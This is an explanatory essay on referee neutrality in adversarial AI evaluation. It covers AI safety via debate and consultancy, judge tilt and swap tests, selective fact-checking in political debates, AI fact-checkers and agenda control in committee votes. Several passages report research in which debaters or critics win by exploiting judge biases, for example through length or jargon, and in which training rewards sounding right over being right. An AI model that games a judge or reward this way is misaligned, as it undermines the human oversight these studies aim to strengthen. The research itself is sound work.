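# Moderator and grader neutrality in adversarial evaluation of AI systems

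## What a neutral referee is, and how a small tilt decides a contest

An adversarial evaluation of AI systems is a contest between two or more systems in which a third party, the referee, decides which did better. The referee may be a person, a panel or another AI system. Developers use such contests to rank chatbots, expose flaws in a model's answers and produce the reward that trains the next model. As a first approximation, a referee is neutral if each side's chance of winning depends only on its merit.

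Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran contests of this kind using detective stories. They gave two language models the same story and had each accuse a different suspect, only one of whom was guilty. A human participant who had not read the story then read the exchange and judged who was guilty.

Four roles in this small set-up can influence the result. The moderator sets the questions, order and time, makes corrections and decides when the exchange ends. Here the moderator was a fixed script of six turns, in which each side described the scene, argued its case and rebutted the other, with side A always speaking first. The grader scores outputs. Here a language model marked every debate against a rubric adapted from competitive debating, and the researchers regenerated any debate that fell short. The judge, here the participant,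 decides who won. The organiser, here the researchers, chooses the tests, admits the contestants and publishes the results. The researchers picked four stories, left out serious crimes, and used as the innocent suspect the one readers of the story had found most suspicious.

Whoever fills each role can favour one side without saying anything false. A side might benefit from speaking first, a rubric that rewards long speeches, a judge who trusts technical language, or an innocent suspect who looks guilty. Liu and colleagues guarded against one of these by having side A accuse the real culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two.

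### AI debate and consultancy

The detective contest is a version of AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains only by beating the other. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange narrows to one point that the judge can settle without surveying every fact about both places. An analogy from complexity theory suggests how much debate could help a judge. A judge who can only check simple steps can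 settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, with one adviser. With two opposed advisers who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, and first tested it with images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time.

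The outcome then depends on the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which the honest side can force the right verdict against any opponent. One side writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the verifier checks only that spot. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the verifier needs to read only a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the problem's size. This guarantee assumes an error-free verifier, which a human judge is not. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood may reject any argument against it. According to *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the judge must find truthful arguments systematically more persuasive than false ones. The paper's ideal judge has neutral priors and does not know which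 answer the untrusted model favours.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, the protocol that researchers usually compare debate with. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers will do no better than chance. Consultancy represents a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. The experts in the study were human, and the questions were about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In both protocols, the judge questioned the experts and chose when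 to stop, so one person was both moderator and judge.

Debate has an advantage in some settings but not in others. Michael and colleagues found no difference when GPT-4 took the experts' place. When a newer model argued, human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made them slightly less accurate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with small or null effects when the judge can already see the relevant information. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 image experiment, found that with a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the arguing system grew more capable, while debate held steady. But debate barely beat pooling the judge's own verdicts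 over random views of the image, so an opponent can evidently protect a judge from some errors without improving the judge's overall accuracy much.

### Noise and tilt

A judge can err in two ways. Noise is error that varies from case to case and favours no side on average. Tilt is a systematic shift in one side's chance of winning that its merit does not explain. Repeated judging averages out noise but not tilt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this distinction by modelling the judge as a source of random answers to each question. If randomness is the only problem, asking often enough recovers the right answer. If the judge is systematically wrong about a question, asking again returns the same mistake, and the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training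 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, average eight verdicts from their judge model to smooth the reward, but they still needed a word limit to stop a critic from winning almost every time by writing at length.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists personal priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of tilt in human judges. It describes designing evaluations that withstand them as an open problem.

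A simple formula shows how noise and tilt combine. Suppose the judge's impression of A's lead over B is m + b + ε, and the judge picks A whenever the total is above zero. Here m is the true difference in merit, b is the tilt, and ε is noise, which is as likely to help A as B. If ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, then

P(A wins) = σ(m + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

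With no tilt and equal merit, A wins half its matches. If b = 0.2 and the contestants are still equal, A wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of its matches. On an Elo-type rating scale, used in chess and public chatbot rankings, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so b is equivalent to 400 × 0.2 / ln 10, or about 35 points. B would have to be about 35 points better than A to win half their matches.

A tilt worth only five extra wins in a hundred has a larger effect over a series of matches, because the noise averages out and the tilt stays. The table gives A's chance of winning the majority of a series when b = 0.2. In the right-hand column, A is slightly worse than its opponent (m = −0.1) and would win 47.5% of matches under an untilted judge.

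| Matches in the series | Equal contestants | A slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 11 | 63% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 94% |

An organiser who distrusts a close result and orders more matches therefore becomes more certain of the wrong winner. The tilt does the most harm when the contestants are nearly equal. If A deserves to win 95% of the time (m = 3), the same tilt adds less than one percentage point.

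Researchers have measured some tilts larger than 0.2. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in their detective debates to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding needless jargon or extra length, and fitted a model of the same logistic form to the verdicts of 369 participants. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the debates were otherwise even, that shift corresponds to a b of about 0.35, or 60 rating points, and the favored side would win a majority of 101 matches 96% of the time. The figure probably overstates the effect of the same tricks in an unselected debate, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six test models in the intended direction and none the other way.

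The formula also assumes that b is constant and the matches are independent, but a real judge may favor one side only on certain subjects, or favor it more when the arguments are hard to follow. A series on a single subject could then show a large tilt that would not appear in a series on other subjects.

### Three meanings of neutrality

These definitions rely heavily on the word "merit", and people who agree that a referee should be neutral often mean different things by "neutral". One meaning is equal procedure, in which both sides get the same time, the same number of questions and the same number of corrections. Another is equal standards applied to unequal conduct. The referee then penalises the side that breaks the rules more often more heavily in total, and the unequal count is no sign of bias. A third is that the side with the right answer wins.

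Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge design is safe. System A argues that it is and makes one false statement. System B argues that it is not and makes four, but B has also found a flaw that would bring the bridge down. A moderator who allows one correction per side follows equal procedure but leaves three of B's false statements uncorrected. If the moderator instead applies an equal standard and corrects every false statement, B is corrected four times and A once. The judge, who cannot check the engineering, then stops trusting B and declares the bridge safe. The more scrupulous moderator has produced the worse verdict, though neither moderator acted in bad faith. Broadcasters who fact-check candidates during a televised debate face the same choice between equal counts and equal standards.

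The right meaning depends on what the contest is for. AI debate is meant to get true answers from systems that the judge cannot check, so the third meaning has to come first. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds this meaning into its theory by defining "debate error" as the gap between the outcome of a debate and the true answer. On that measure, a judge who gives each side half of the verdicts does no better than a coin flip, since in most of these experiments one side is always wrong. A ranking of chatbots by the quality of their prose has no true answer, so the most we can ask of the referee is to apply equal standards. The m in the formula therefore stands for being right in a debate and for writing well in a prose ranking, so a fluent liar has a low m in the debate and a high m in the ranking.

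### The swap test

A referee's neutrality is hard to observe directly, but a swap test can easily expose one sign of tilt. The test repeats the contest with the positions or labels exchanged, to see whether the same content still wins. Irving and colleagues suggested an early form in which the systems debate each question twice, so that each goes first once.

A contestant's win rates from the two seats give estimates of both the tilt and its lead in merit. If the first seat has a tilt b in its favor, a contestant with a lead in merit of m wins σ(m + b) of its matches from that seat and σ(m − b) from the other, where σ is the logistic function. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so the log-odds of these two rates are m + b and m − b. Half their difference is b, and half their sum is m.

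In a four-pixel version of the digit experiment, where the dishonest program could change its claim during the game, the honest program won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. In log-odds, moving second was therefore worth about 0.37 and arguing for the truth about 0.41, so the order of play mattered nearly as much as being right. When the dishonest program had to commit to its claim in advance, the honest program won 83.8% of games moving first and 86.7% moving second, which made moving second worth only 0.12 and arguing for the truth 1.76. The tilt came from rules that let the second player respond to the first, and requiring the dishonest program to commit in advance removed most of it.

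A single reversed verdict proves little, because a noisy referee will sometimes reverse itself on identical material. Reversals are evidence of tilt when, over many contests, more of them favor one seat or label than the other. A referee with this pattern is not neutral, so passing the swap test is necessary for neutrality.

Passing a swap test is not enough to show that a judge is neutral. A swap reveals only a tilt tied to whatever was exchanged. If a grader prefers long answers, or answers in its own style, changing their order won't expose the preference, because each answer keeps its length and style. A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Carro and colleagues instructed a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, to start from a false belief about the topic, and ran their debates in both orders. The judge chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after them. A judge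 swayed only by position would have scored about 50%. To score 8%, the judge must have been wrong in both orders in more than four-fifths of the pairs.

Carro and colleagues could detect this failure because they knew which statements were true. The other experiments used detective stories, handwritten digits and reading-comprehension questions, which also have known answers. When nobody knows the answer, a judge that is wrong every time can still pass the swap test.

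## Selective fact-checking: what happens when one side is checked more

A moderator who corrects only genuine falsehoods can still mislead an audience by looking for them mainly on one side. Suppose debaters A and B each make ten claims, three of them false, and the moderator checks six of A's claims and one of B's, all picked at random. On average, the moderator will catch 1.8 of A's falsehoods and 0.3 of B's. An audience that counts corrections will therefore think A is six times as dishonest, although both made three false claims. A will receive more corrections than B in 88% of such debates, and fewer in 1%.

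Viewers ought to divide the number of errors caught by the number of checks, which gives an average of 30% for both debaters. They can rarely do this, because they hear the corrections but not the checks that found nothing wrong. Even if they could, a single check of B would give a rate of either 0% or 100%.

Dividing falsehoods found by checks made also misleads when the moderator sensibly starts with the most suspicious claims. If the false claims are always the ones that sound most doubtful, six checks of A find all three of its falsehoods, and one check of B finds one. The rate is 50% for A and 100% for B, so B looks twice as dishonest because it was checked less.

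| | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims out of ten | 3 | 3 |
| Claims checked | 6 | 1 |
| Average catches, random checks | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Average catches per check, random checks | 30% | 30% |
| Catches, most doubtful claims first | 3 | 1 |
| Catches per check, most doubtful claims first | 50% | 100% |

A raw count of errors caught makes the more heavily checked debater look worse, while a catch rate can do the same to the other debater. A fair comparison requires checking every claim or a random sample from each side.

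### Whether a checker's record can reveal its bias

People have argued for years over figures like these about PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates politicians' statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, counted its articles from January 2009 to January 2013 and found about 2,200 checks of Republicans and 1,200 of Democrats. If "false" includes everything from "half-true" down, PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones false, or roughly 1,500 statements against 670. A reader who counts the false ratings will find 2.3 times as many for Republicans, although their rate of false ratings is only 1.2 times as high.

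Fact-checkers and some scholars take the gap as evidence that Republicans spread more falsehoods, while critics attribute it to bias in choosing what to check. To find out which motives could produce such a gap, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois analysed a game between two politicians (L and R), a fact-checker and the voters.

On each issue in the game, at least one politician has a true fact to support her case. Politician L lacks one with probability p, and politician R with probability q. A politician without a true fact can admit it and lose the election, or make one up. When both report a fact, the checker picks one of them and reveals whether her fact is true. Voters prefer a politician with a true fact, but a random swing in popularity also affects the result. Winning is worth 1. A politician caught making up a fact loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost" c, representing the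 damage to her reputation.

Take an impartial checker who wants only to catch falsehoods, whoever utters them. If L's reported facts were more likely to be false than R's, the checker would examine L every time. L would then stop making things up, and the checker would do better to switch to R. The same reasoning rules out always checking R. The game settles down only when both politicians' reported facts are equally likely to be false, so that the checker has no reason to prefer either target. If L invents a fact with probability x when she lacks one, and R does so with probability y, this condition is

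p · x = q · y.

An impartial checker must therefore find the same share of falsehoods on both sides, even if one side lacks true facts more often. That side has to lie less often when it lacks a true fact.

With p = 0.3, q = 0.4 and c = 0.1, for example, L lies whenever she lacks a fact and R lies 75% of the time. A fact reported by either politician is then false one time in three. The checker examines R 71% of the time, which makes lying and confessing equally attractive to R because the expected shame (0.71 × 0.1) equals her chance of escaping the check and winning (0.29 × 0.25). So an impartial checker may well examine R more, but it will not find a larger share of her facts to be false than of L's. If c is above 0.25 in this example, both politicians fear exposure enough for the checker to divide its attention evenly.

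PolitiFact checked Republicans more and also rated a larger share of their statements false, which no impartial checker in this game would do. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois found two kinds of bias that could explain it. In the mild kind, the checker still wants to catch everyone but values catching L more, by a factor v. The condition becomes v · p · x = q · y, so L's facts must be false less often than R's. The politician the checker is keener to catch ends up with the cleaner record because the threat of being caught deters her from using false facts. If L is the Democrats, this fits PolitiFact's pattern as long as the shame cost is low and Republicans lack true facts more often. A checker could have this preference without being hostile to Democrats, for instance if its readers lean Democratic and it cares most about the falsehoods they are likely to hear. Matching the observed shares would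 require a v of only about 1.23.

A strongly biased checker wants to catch one side's falsehoods and confirm the other side's truths. A strong bias towards Democrats can produce the pattern if the shame cost is low and confirming a Democrat's claim is rewarding enough, because the checker then examines Democrats often enough to keep them fairly honest. A strong bias towards Republicans cannot produce it. If the game is an accurate model, PolitiFact was either mildly biased against Democrats or strongly biased in their favour, and its record fits both.

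Impartial checking is not always best for voters either. When the shame cost is low, voters do best if the checker examines the politician who more often lacks a fact just often enough to stop her lying altogether, and uses the remaining checks on her opponent. In the example, this means examining R 83% of the time instead of 71%. R then never lies, so an impartial checker trying to catch lies would not keep examining her this often. The policy closes only a sixth of the gap between what voters get from the impartial checker and what they would get if they knew every fact. Above a shame cost of about 0.35, the impartial checker does as well for voters as any other.

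#### The assumptions behind the result

Under the game's assumption that at least one politician always has a true fact, the two can never both be wrong on the same issue, so their shares of falsehood can add up to at most 100%. PolitiFact's shares add up to 125%, so the game can reproduce the direction of the gap but not the actual figures. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois also analysed a version in which both politicians may lack a fact. In that version, an impartial checker still did not produce the pattern, but they did not extend the analysis to biased checkers.

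I would put more weight on another assumption, that the checker chooses whom to examine but not which of her claims.

Real checkers choose from thousands of statements, and an impartial one would compare the next claim worth checking on each side, not the two sides' averages. Suppose such a checker examines every claim that has at least an even chance of being false. Republicans make 1,050 claims that are 90% likely to be false and 1,150 that are 50% likely to be false, while Democrats make 180 and 1,020 such claims, respectively. The checker would then examine 2,200 Republican claims and 1,200 Democratic ones, and find 69% and 56% of them false. These numbers are invented, but they match PolitiFact's record without any bias by the checker. The example assumes that politicians keep making claims that are very likely to be false even though they expect to be checked, which cannot happen in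 the game.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2022), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, found that politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a negative fact-check, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, for at least two months. The politicians also made fewer verifiable statements, a way to evade checking that the game leaves out. Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, found that fact-checks cut the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and that users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. Checks evidently deter some falsehoods, but effects of this size give little reason to expect checks to make the two parties' records equally accurate.

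Still, it isn't safe to assume that fact-checkers are impartial. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) compared the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all affiliated with media outlets and committed to non-partisanship, and found that their political content differed in ways that reflected their outlets' slant. But PolitiFact's totals alone can't establish either that it was biased or that Republicans lied more. That would require knowing which claims it considered but didn't check.

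### How corrections move an audience

Unequal checking affects the result of a contest only if the audience reacts to the checks. The political scientist Amanda Wintersieck tested this with 321 people and an edited recording of a 2013 debate between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono, the candidates for governor of New Jersey. In nine versions, a banner showed a fact-check from Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact. When the banner confirmed a candidate's statement, viewers rated that candidate's performance higher and were more likely to say the candidate had won. Calling the statement false had the opposite effect, and calling it "half true" made no difference compared with no fact-check.

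The reported shifts in voting intention were large. Independents were 40% less likely to say they would vote for the Republican after a banner described his statements as mostly false, and strong Republicans were 12% less likely. The exact sizes are not very reliable, because each version had only about 32 viewers on average, even before they were divided by party. Another reason to doubt them is the odd result that fact-checks against the Democrat made strong Democrats 20% more likely to choose the Republican, but independents only 7% more likely.

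Fact-checks can change people's beliefs even when the checker is openly partisan. Wintersieck found no sign that the source of the fact-check mattered. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, tested this more directly by showing 216 Americans false political headlines with a warning from a "Blue Fact-Checker", a warning from a "Red Fact-Checker" or no warning. Warnings from either checker reduced belief in the headlines, including among people of the opposite political leaning. This helps correct individual falsehoods, but it is a problem in a contest, because a checker that corrects only one side keeps its influence even when everyone knows which side it prefers.

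Selective checking can also make the claims that nobody corrects more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, readers found the false headlines without warnings more believable than did readers who saw no warnings at all. The evidence is mixed. An experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, published the same year, found that warning tags did not change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were.

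An audience can reasonably put some added trust in claims the moderator leaves uncorrected, but how much depends on how thoroughly the moderator checked. In the opening example with random checks, an average of 1.2 of A's 8.2 uncorrected claims are false (15%), compared with 2.7 of B's 9.7 (28%). An audience that believes the moderator checked both debaters equally will trust B's remaining claims too much.

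Both problems would be reduced if the moderator also announced when a claim passed a check. In the example, the moderator would then report an average of 4.2 confirmed claims for A alongside the 1.8 false ones, and Wintersieck's results suggest that viewers would give A credit for the confirmed claims. The audience would also learn that the moderator had checked only one of B's claims. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the implied truth effect, because readers no longer assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

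### The ABC debate of 10 September 2024

David Muir and Linsey Davis of ABC News moderated the presidential debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on 10 September 2024. CNN's transcript of the first hour, *2024 Presidential Debate* (2024), contains four corrections, all of Trump. Davis said that no state allows anyone to kill a baby after birth. Muir cited the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, to dispute Trump's claim that immigrants there were eating pets, and the FBI to dispute his claim that crime was soaring. Muir also said that judges had found no widespread fraud in the 2020 election. The rest of the debate, transcribed in Rev's *Harris vs Trump Presidential Debate*, contains no corrections of either candidate.

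The count is therefore four to none, as in ABC News' *As Trump and Harris spar, ABC's moderators grapple with conducting a debate* (2024). Fox News counted five by including Muir's remark that a question had been about Trump, not former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, although the remark did not dispute any fact. A column in the student newspaper The Slate counted only two. Trump complained afterwards that the debate had been "three on one".

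Whether it was fair to correct Trump four times and Harris never depends on how many false claims each candidate made. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, reported an initial count by CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale of at least 33 false claims by Trump and one by Harris, plus a few of hers that were misleading or lacked context. By that count, the moderators corrected about 12% of Trump's false claims. At the same rate, Harris's one false claim would have had an 88% chance of going uncorrected.

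Critics would reject Dale's count, but even if Harris had made ten false claims, each with the same 12% chance of being corrected, there would still have been a 27% chance that none were corrected. That chance would have fallen below 5% only at about two dozen false claims. The tally is therefore weak evidence of a double standard, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

Equal standards can produce very unequal counts, as in the bridge example, and so can equal scrutiny, which means examining the same share of each candidate's claims. By Dale's figures, the moderators would have had to ignore nearly all of Trump's false claims to correct both candidates the same number of times.

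A better test of equal standards is to compare similar claims. Fox News pointed to Harris's statement about the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, in which she described a mob "spewing antisemitic hate" and then said Trump had said there were fine people "on each side". In his original remarks, Trump had also said that he did not mean neo-Nazis and white nationalists and that people should condemn them totally. The moderators did not challenge Harris's statement, but Trump did. They also did not challenge Trump's claim that the United States had left $85 billion of military equipment in Afghanistan. The Slate put the figure at about $7 billion. Both omissions are consistent with a policy of correcting only the most blatant falsehoods, but the moderators had not announced such a policy, so nobody could check whether they followed it.

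#### Who should do the correcting

Four days before the debate, Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, argued in Poynter (2024) that moderators should correct false claims, because many voters pay attention late and can't tell which claims are false without some cues. She recommended that moderators make brief corrections on important subjects and then move on. As a model, she cited Kristen Welker, who moderated a 2020 debate between Trump and Joe Biden. When Trump said that separated migrant children were well cared for, Welker replied only that some had not yet been reunited with their families.

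The opposing view is that moderators lack the time to fact-check well. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why moderators aren't the best option for fact-checking debates* (2016), the debate historian Alan Schroeder said that the time belongs to the candidates, and preferred written checks by organisations that had done the research. Slate argued that the opponent should respond to falsehoods instead, because moderators can't correct them all and so will always be inconsistent. A moderator's correction may also be disputable. Holan's own example is from 2012, when Candy Crowley told Mitt Romney that Barack Obama had called the attack in Benghazi an act of terror. Obama asked her to repeat the correction louder, and she then conceded that Romney was partly right. Axios' *Conservatives cry foul as ABC fact-checks debate* (2024) reported that conservatives challenged the accuracy of Davis's correction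 about abortion after the ABC debate.

CNN had tried the alternative that June, when its moderators corrected neither Trump nor Biden (Gold, 2024, *ABC debate moderators live fact-checked Trump’s false claims from the stage*). This treats the candidates equally in one sense, but it favours whoever makes more false claims if the opponent can't answer them. Biden's own party criticised him for failing to answer Trump's false claims. AI debate also relies on opponents to correct each other, so it has the same weakness when one side is much better at spotting errors.

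Outside checkers avoid the time pressure, but many viewers will never read their work. Banners like those in Wintersieck's experiment could show it to a live audience without making the moderator a participant, although someone would still have to choose which claims to check. On balance, Holan's argument is stronger when falsehoods are blatant, important and easy to anticipate, provided the moderators publish their threshold in advance. Schroeder's worry about snap judgements is more persuasive for anything subtler. Random audits, challenge rights and tools that verify quotations can also limit the moderator's freedom to choose a target.

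### AI models as checkers

Even without a candidate to support, an AI checker may examine some kinds of claim more closely than others. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in computer code, using notes from an automatic code-analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present (a false assurance), and others listed an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The models had the code and could have tested either kind of note against it.

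Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, the models mostly checked the alarms. False assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models responded by looking for the safety check and finding it. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by an average of 0.16 more than false alarms did (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24).

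These were audits, but the same habit would matter in a debate over whether a program is safe. The judge would check the accuser's claims and take the defender's reassurances on trust. Swapping the speaking order would not reveal this bias.

Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The best such instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new data. Liu and Gao did better by having the model verify each note in a separate step and then showing it the notes that had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

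AI checkers can also go wrong after examining both sides. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a third moderates and judges the debate. Without special training, the third model often gave a neutral verdict, such as "not enough evidence", even when the evidence was sufficient to decide. It gave the wrong verdict on 936 of 3,068 claims used to build a training set. The researchers then trained it on these debates with the errors corrected, and the full system beat earlier methods by 2.6 to 5.8% in accuracy.

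When one side is right, a neutral verdict denies it a win and spares the other side a loss, even though the verdict may look fair. A debater with a weak case could exploit a judge who gives such verdicts by making the question look complicated.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found the opposite error using the same collection of real-world claims, AVeriTeC. Xu selected 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", meaning that the evidence included both substantial support and substantial refutation. A panel of three AI judges labeled 18.7% of them supported or refuted. Four newer models, judging individually, did so for between 21.3% and 48.0%, although their instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged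 use by patients with lung disease. The panel labeled the claim "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. The models made the same kind of error about as often when the evidence was missing. No independent reviewers have confirmed the "conflicting" labels, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

The two findings are compatible, because Xu counted errors on claims that called for a neutral verdict, and He and colleagues describe errors on claims that called for a decisive one. The debate format may also matter, because it supplies a determined case for each side of every claim, which could make settled questions look open. The errors Xu counted would tilt a contest only if they favoured one side, and the overall rates do not show whether they did.

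Xu asked two of the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. They said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, which suggests that they had often noticed the conflict or could have.

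## Control of questions, order and stopping

A moderator who corrects nobody and expresses no opinion can still decide who wins by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose three judges must choose one of three AI systems, A, B and C, and rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

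Three judges compare two of three systems by majority vote, and the winner then meets the remaining system. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If the moderator opens with A against B, C wins overall. Opening with B against C makes A the overall winner, and opening with A against C makes B the overall winner. With these preferences, the system held back until the last vote always wins, so the moderator can choose the winner by choosing the order.

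Judges who look ahead can upset this plan. Suppose A faces B first, and the winner faces C. Judge 1, who ranks C last, can foresee that A would lose to C but B would beat C, so judge 1 does better to vote for B, which then wins. A moderator who expects judges to look ahead can still pick the winner. If all three do so, opening with B against C makes C win, because judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A and know that B would lose to A. The moderator loses control only when unsure how the judges will vote.

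The trick also requires a cycle like the one in the table, because an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes (a Condorcet winner) wins in any order. If the three judges ranked the options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings).

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that cycles become normal when options differ in more than one respect. His theorem concerns committee members who each have an ideal policy, such as particular levels of spending on roads and schools, and who always vote for whichever of two proposals is closer to it. Unless the members' ideals are arranged very symmetrically, every proposal loses to some other, and a finite series of majority votes can lead the committee from any policy to any other, including one that every member likes less than the starting policy.

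For example, suppose three members' ideals form a triangle with sides six units long, and the current policy is at its centre. The moderator proposes a policy just short of the current one's mirror image across the line joining the ideals of members 1 and 2. Members 1 and 2 vote for it because it is slightly closer to both their ideals, although it is about twice as far from member 3's as the current policy is. The moderator then does the same with members 1 and 3, and finally with members 2 and 3.

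| Policy | Votes in favour | Distance from member 1 | Distance from member 2 | Distance from member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| After one vote | Members 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| After two votes | Members 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| After three votes | Members 2 and 3 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 6.9 |

Each majority gained a little from its vote, too little to show in the rounded figures, but everyone ended up much worse off. To do this, the moderator must know the members' ideals and be free to propose anything, and the members must neither look ahead nor stop the voting. If the options differ in only one respect, such as total spending, the theorem does not apply, because the middle member's ideal beats every alternative.

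### How far committees resist

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real decision, which they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a large flying club that was to meet once and choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine, who had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, divided the decision into a series of votes designed to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

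A single meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran experiments. They paid participants different amounts depending on which option their group chose, which let them fix everyone's preferences and change only the agenda. Each vote divided the options into sets and eliminated some of them. A participant whose favourite was in the same set as an option she disliked had to decide whether to judge each set by its best option, its worst or the average. Plott and Levine's model used these ways of voting to predict the result of each agenda. Most groups chose the option their agenda was designed to produce. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), their companion article, points out that groups routinely narrow their options in this way, through committee reports, common consent or a chair's decision.

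The participants in these experiments could hardly talk to one another, and several theories predicted that conversation would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott designed an experiment to encourage discussion (*Communication and Agenda Influence*, 1978), but the agenda was still a predominant factor in the group's choice. Experience seems to weaken the agenda's influence more. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that committees mostly voted sincerely at first, even when members knew one another's preferences, and began to vote strategically only after several meetings with the same agenda.

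A chair who controls only the order of votes can still gain from it. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees of three vote on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Purely selfish members would reject all three in any order, because each proposal hurts a majority and nobody can enforce a promise to trade votes. But people do return favours, and members whose own proposals came later often supported the early ones in the hope of getting support in return. Early proposals were therefore more likely to pass.

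The experiment had 225 participants. In some committees a chair set the order, and in others the order was random. Most chairs chose an order that suited them, and they benefited from doing so, especially when everyone could see how the others had voted. Members disadvantaged by the order voted less often for the chair's proposal, mainly when the ballot was secret, but the drop was too small to deter the chairs. One reason is that chairs returned support more often than other members did. Committees with chairs also passed more proposals, and each one passed raised the group's total by two points, so the chair's gain did not come entirely at the other members' expense.

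People may not object to this kind of influence even when it is extensive. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob steered groups towards a designer's preferred outcome by choosing subcommittees, chairs and voting rules, and the participants thought the mechanism was fair. Contestants' satisfaction with a moderator is therefore poor evidence that the moderator is neutral.

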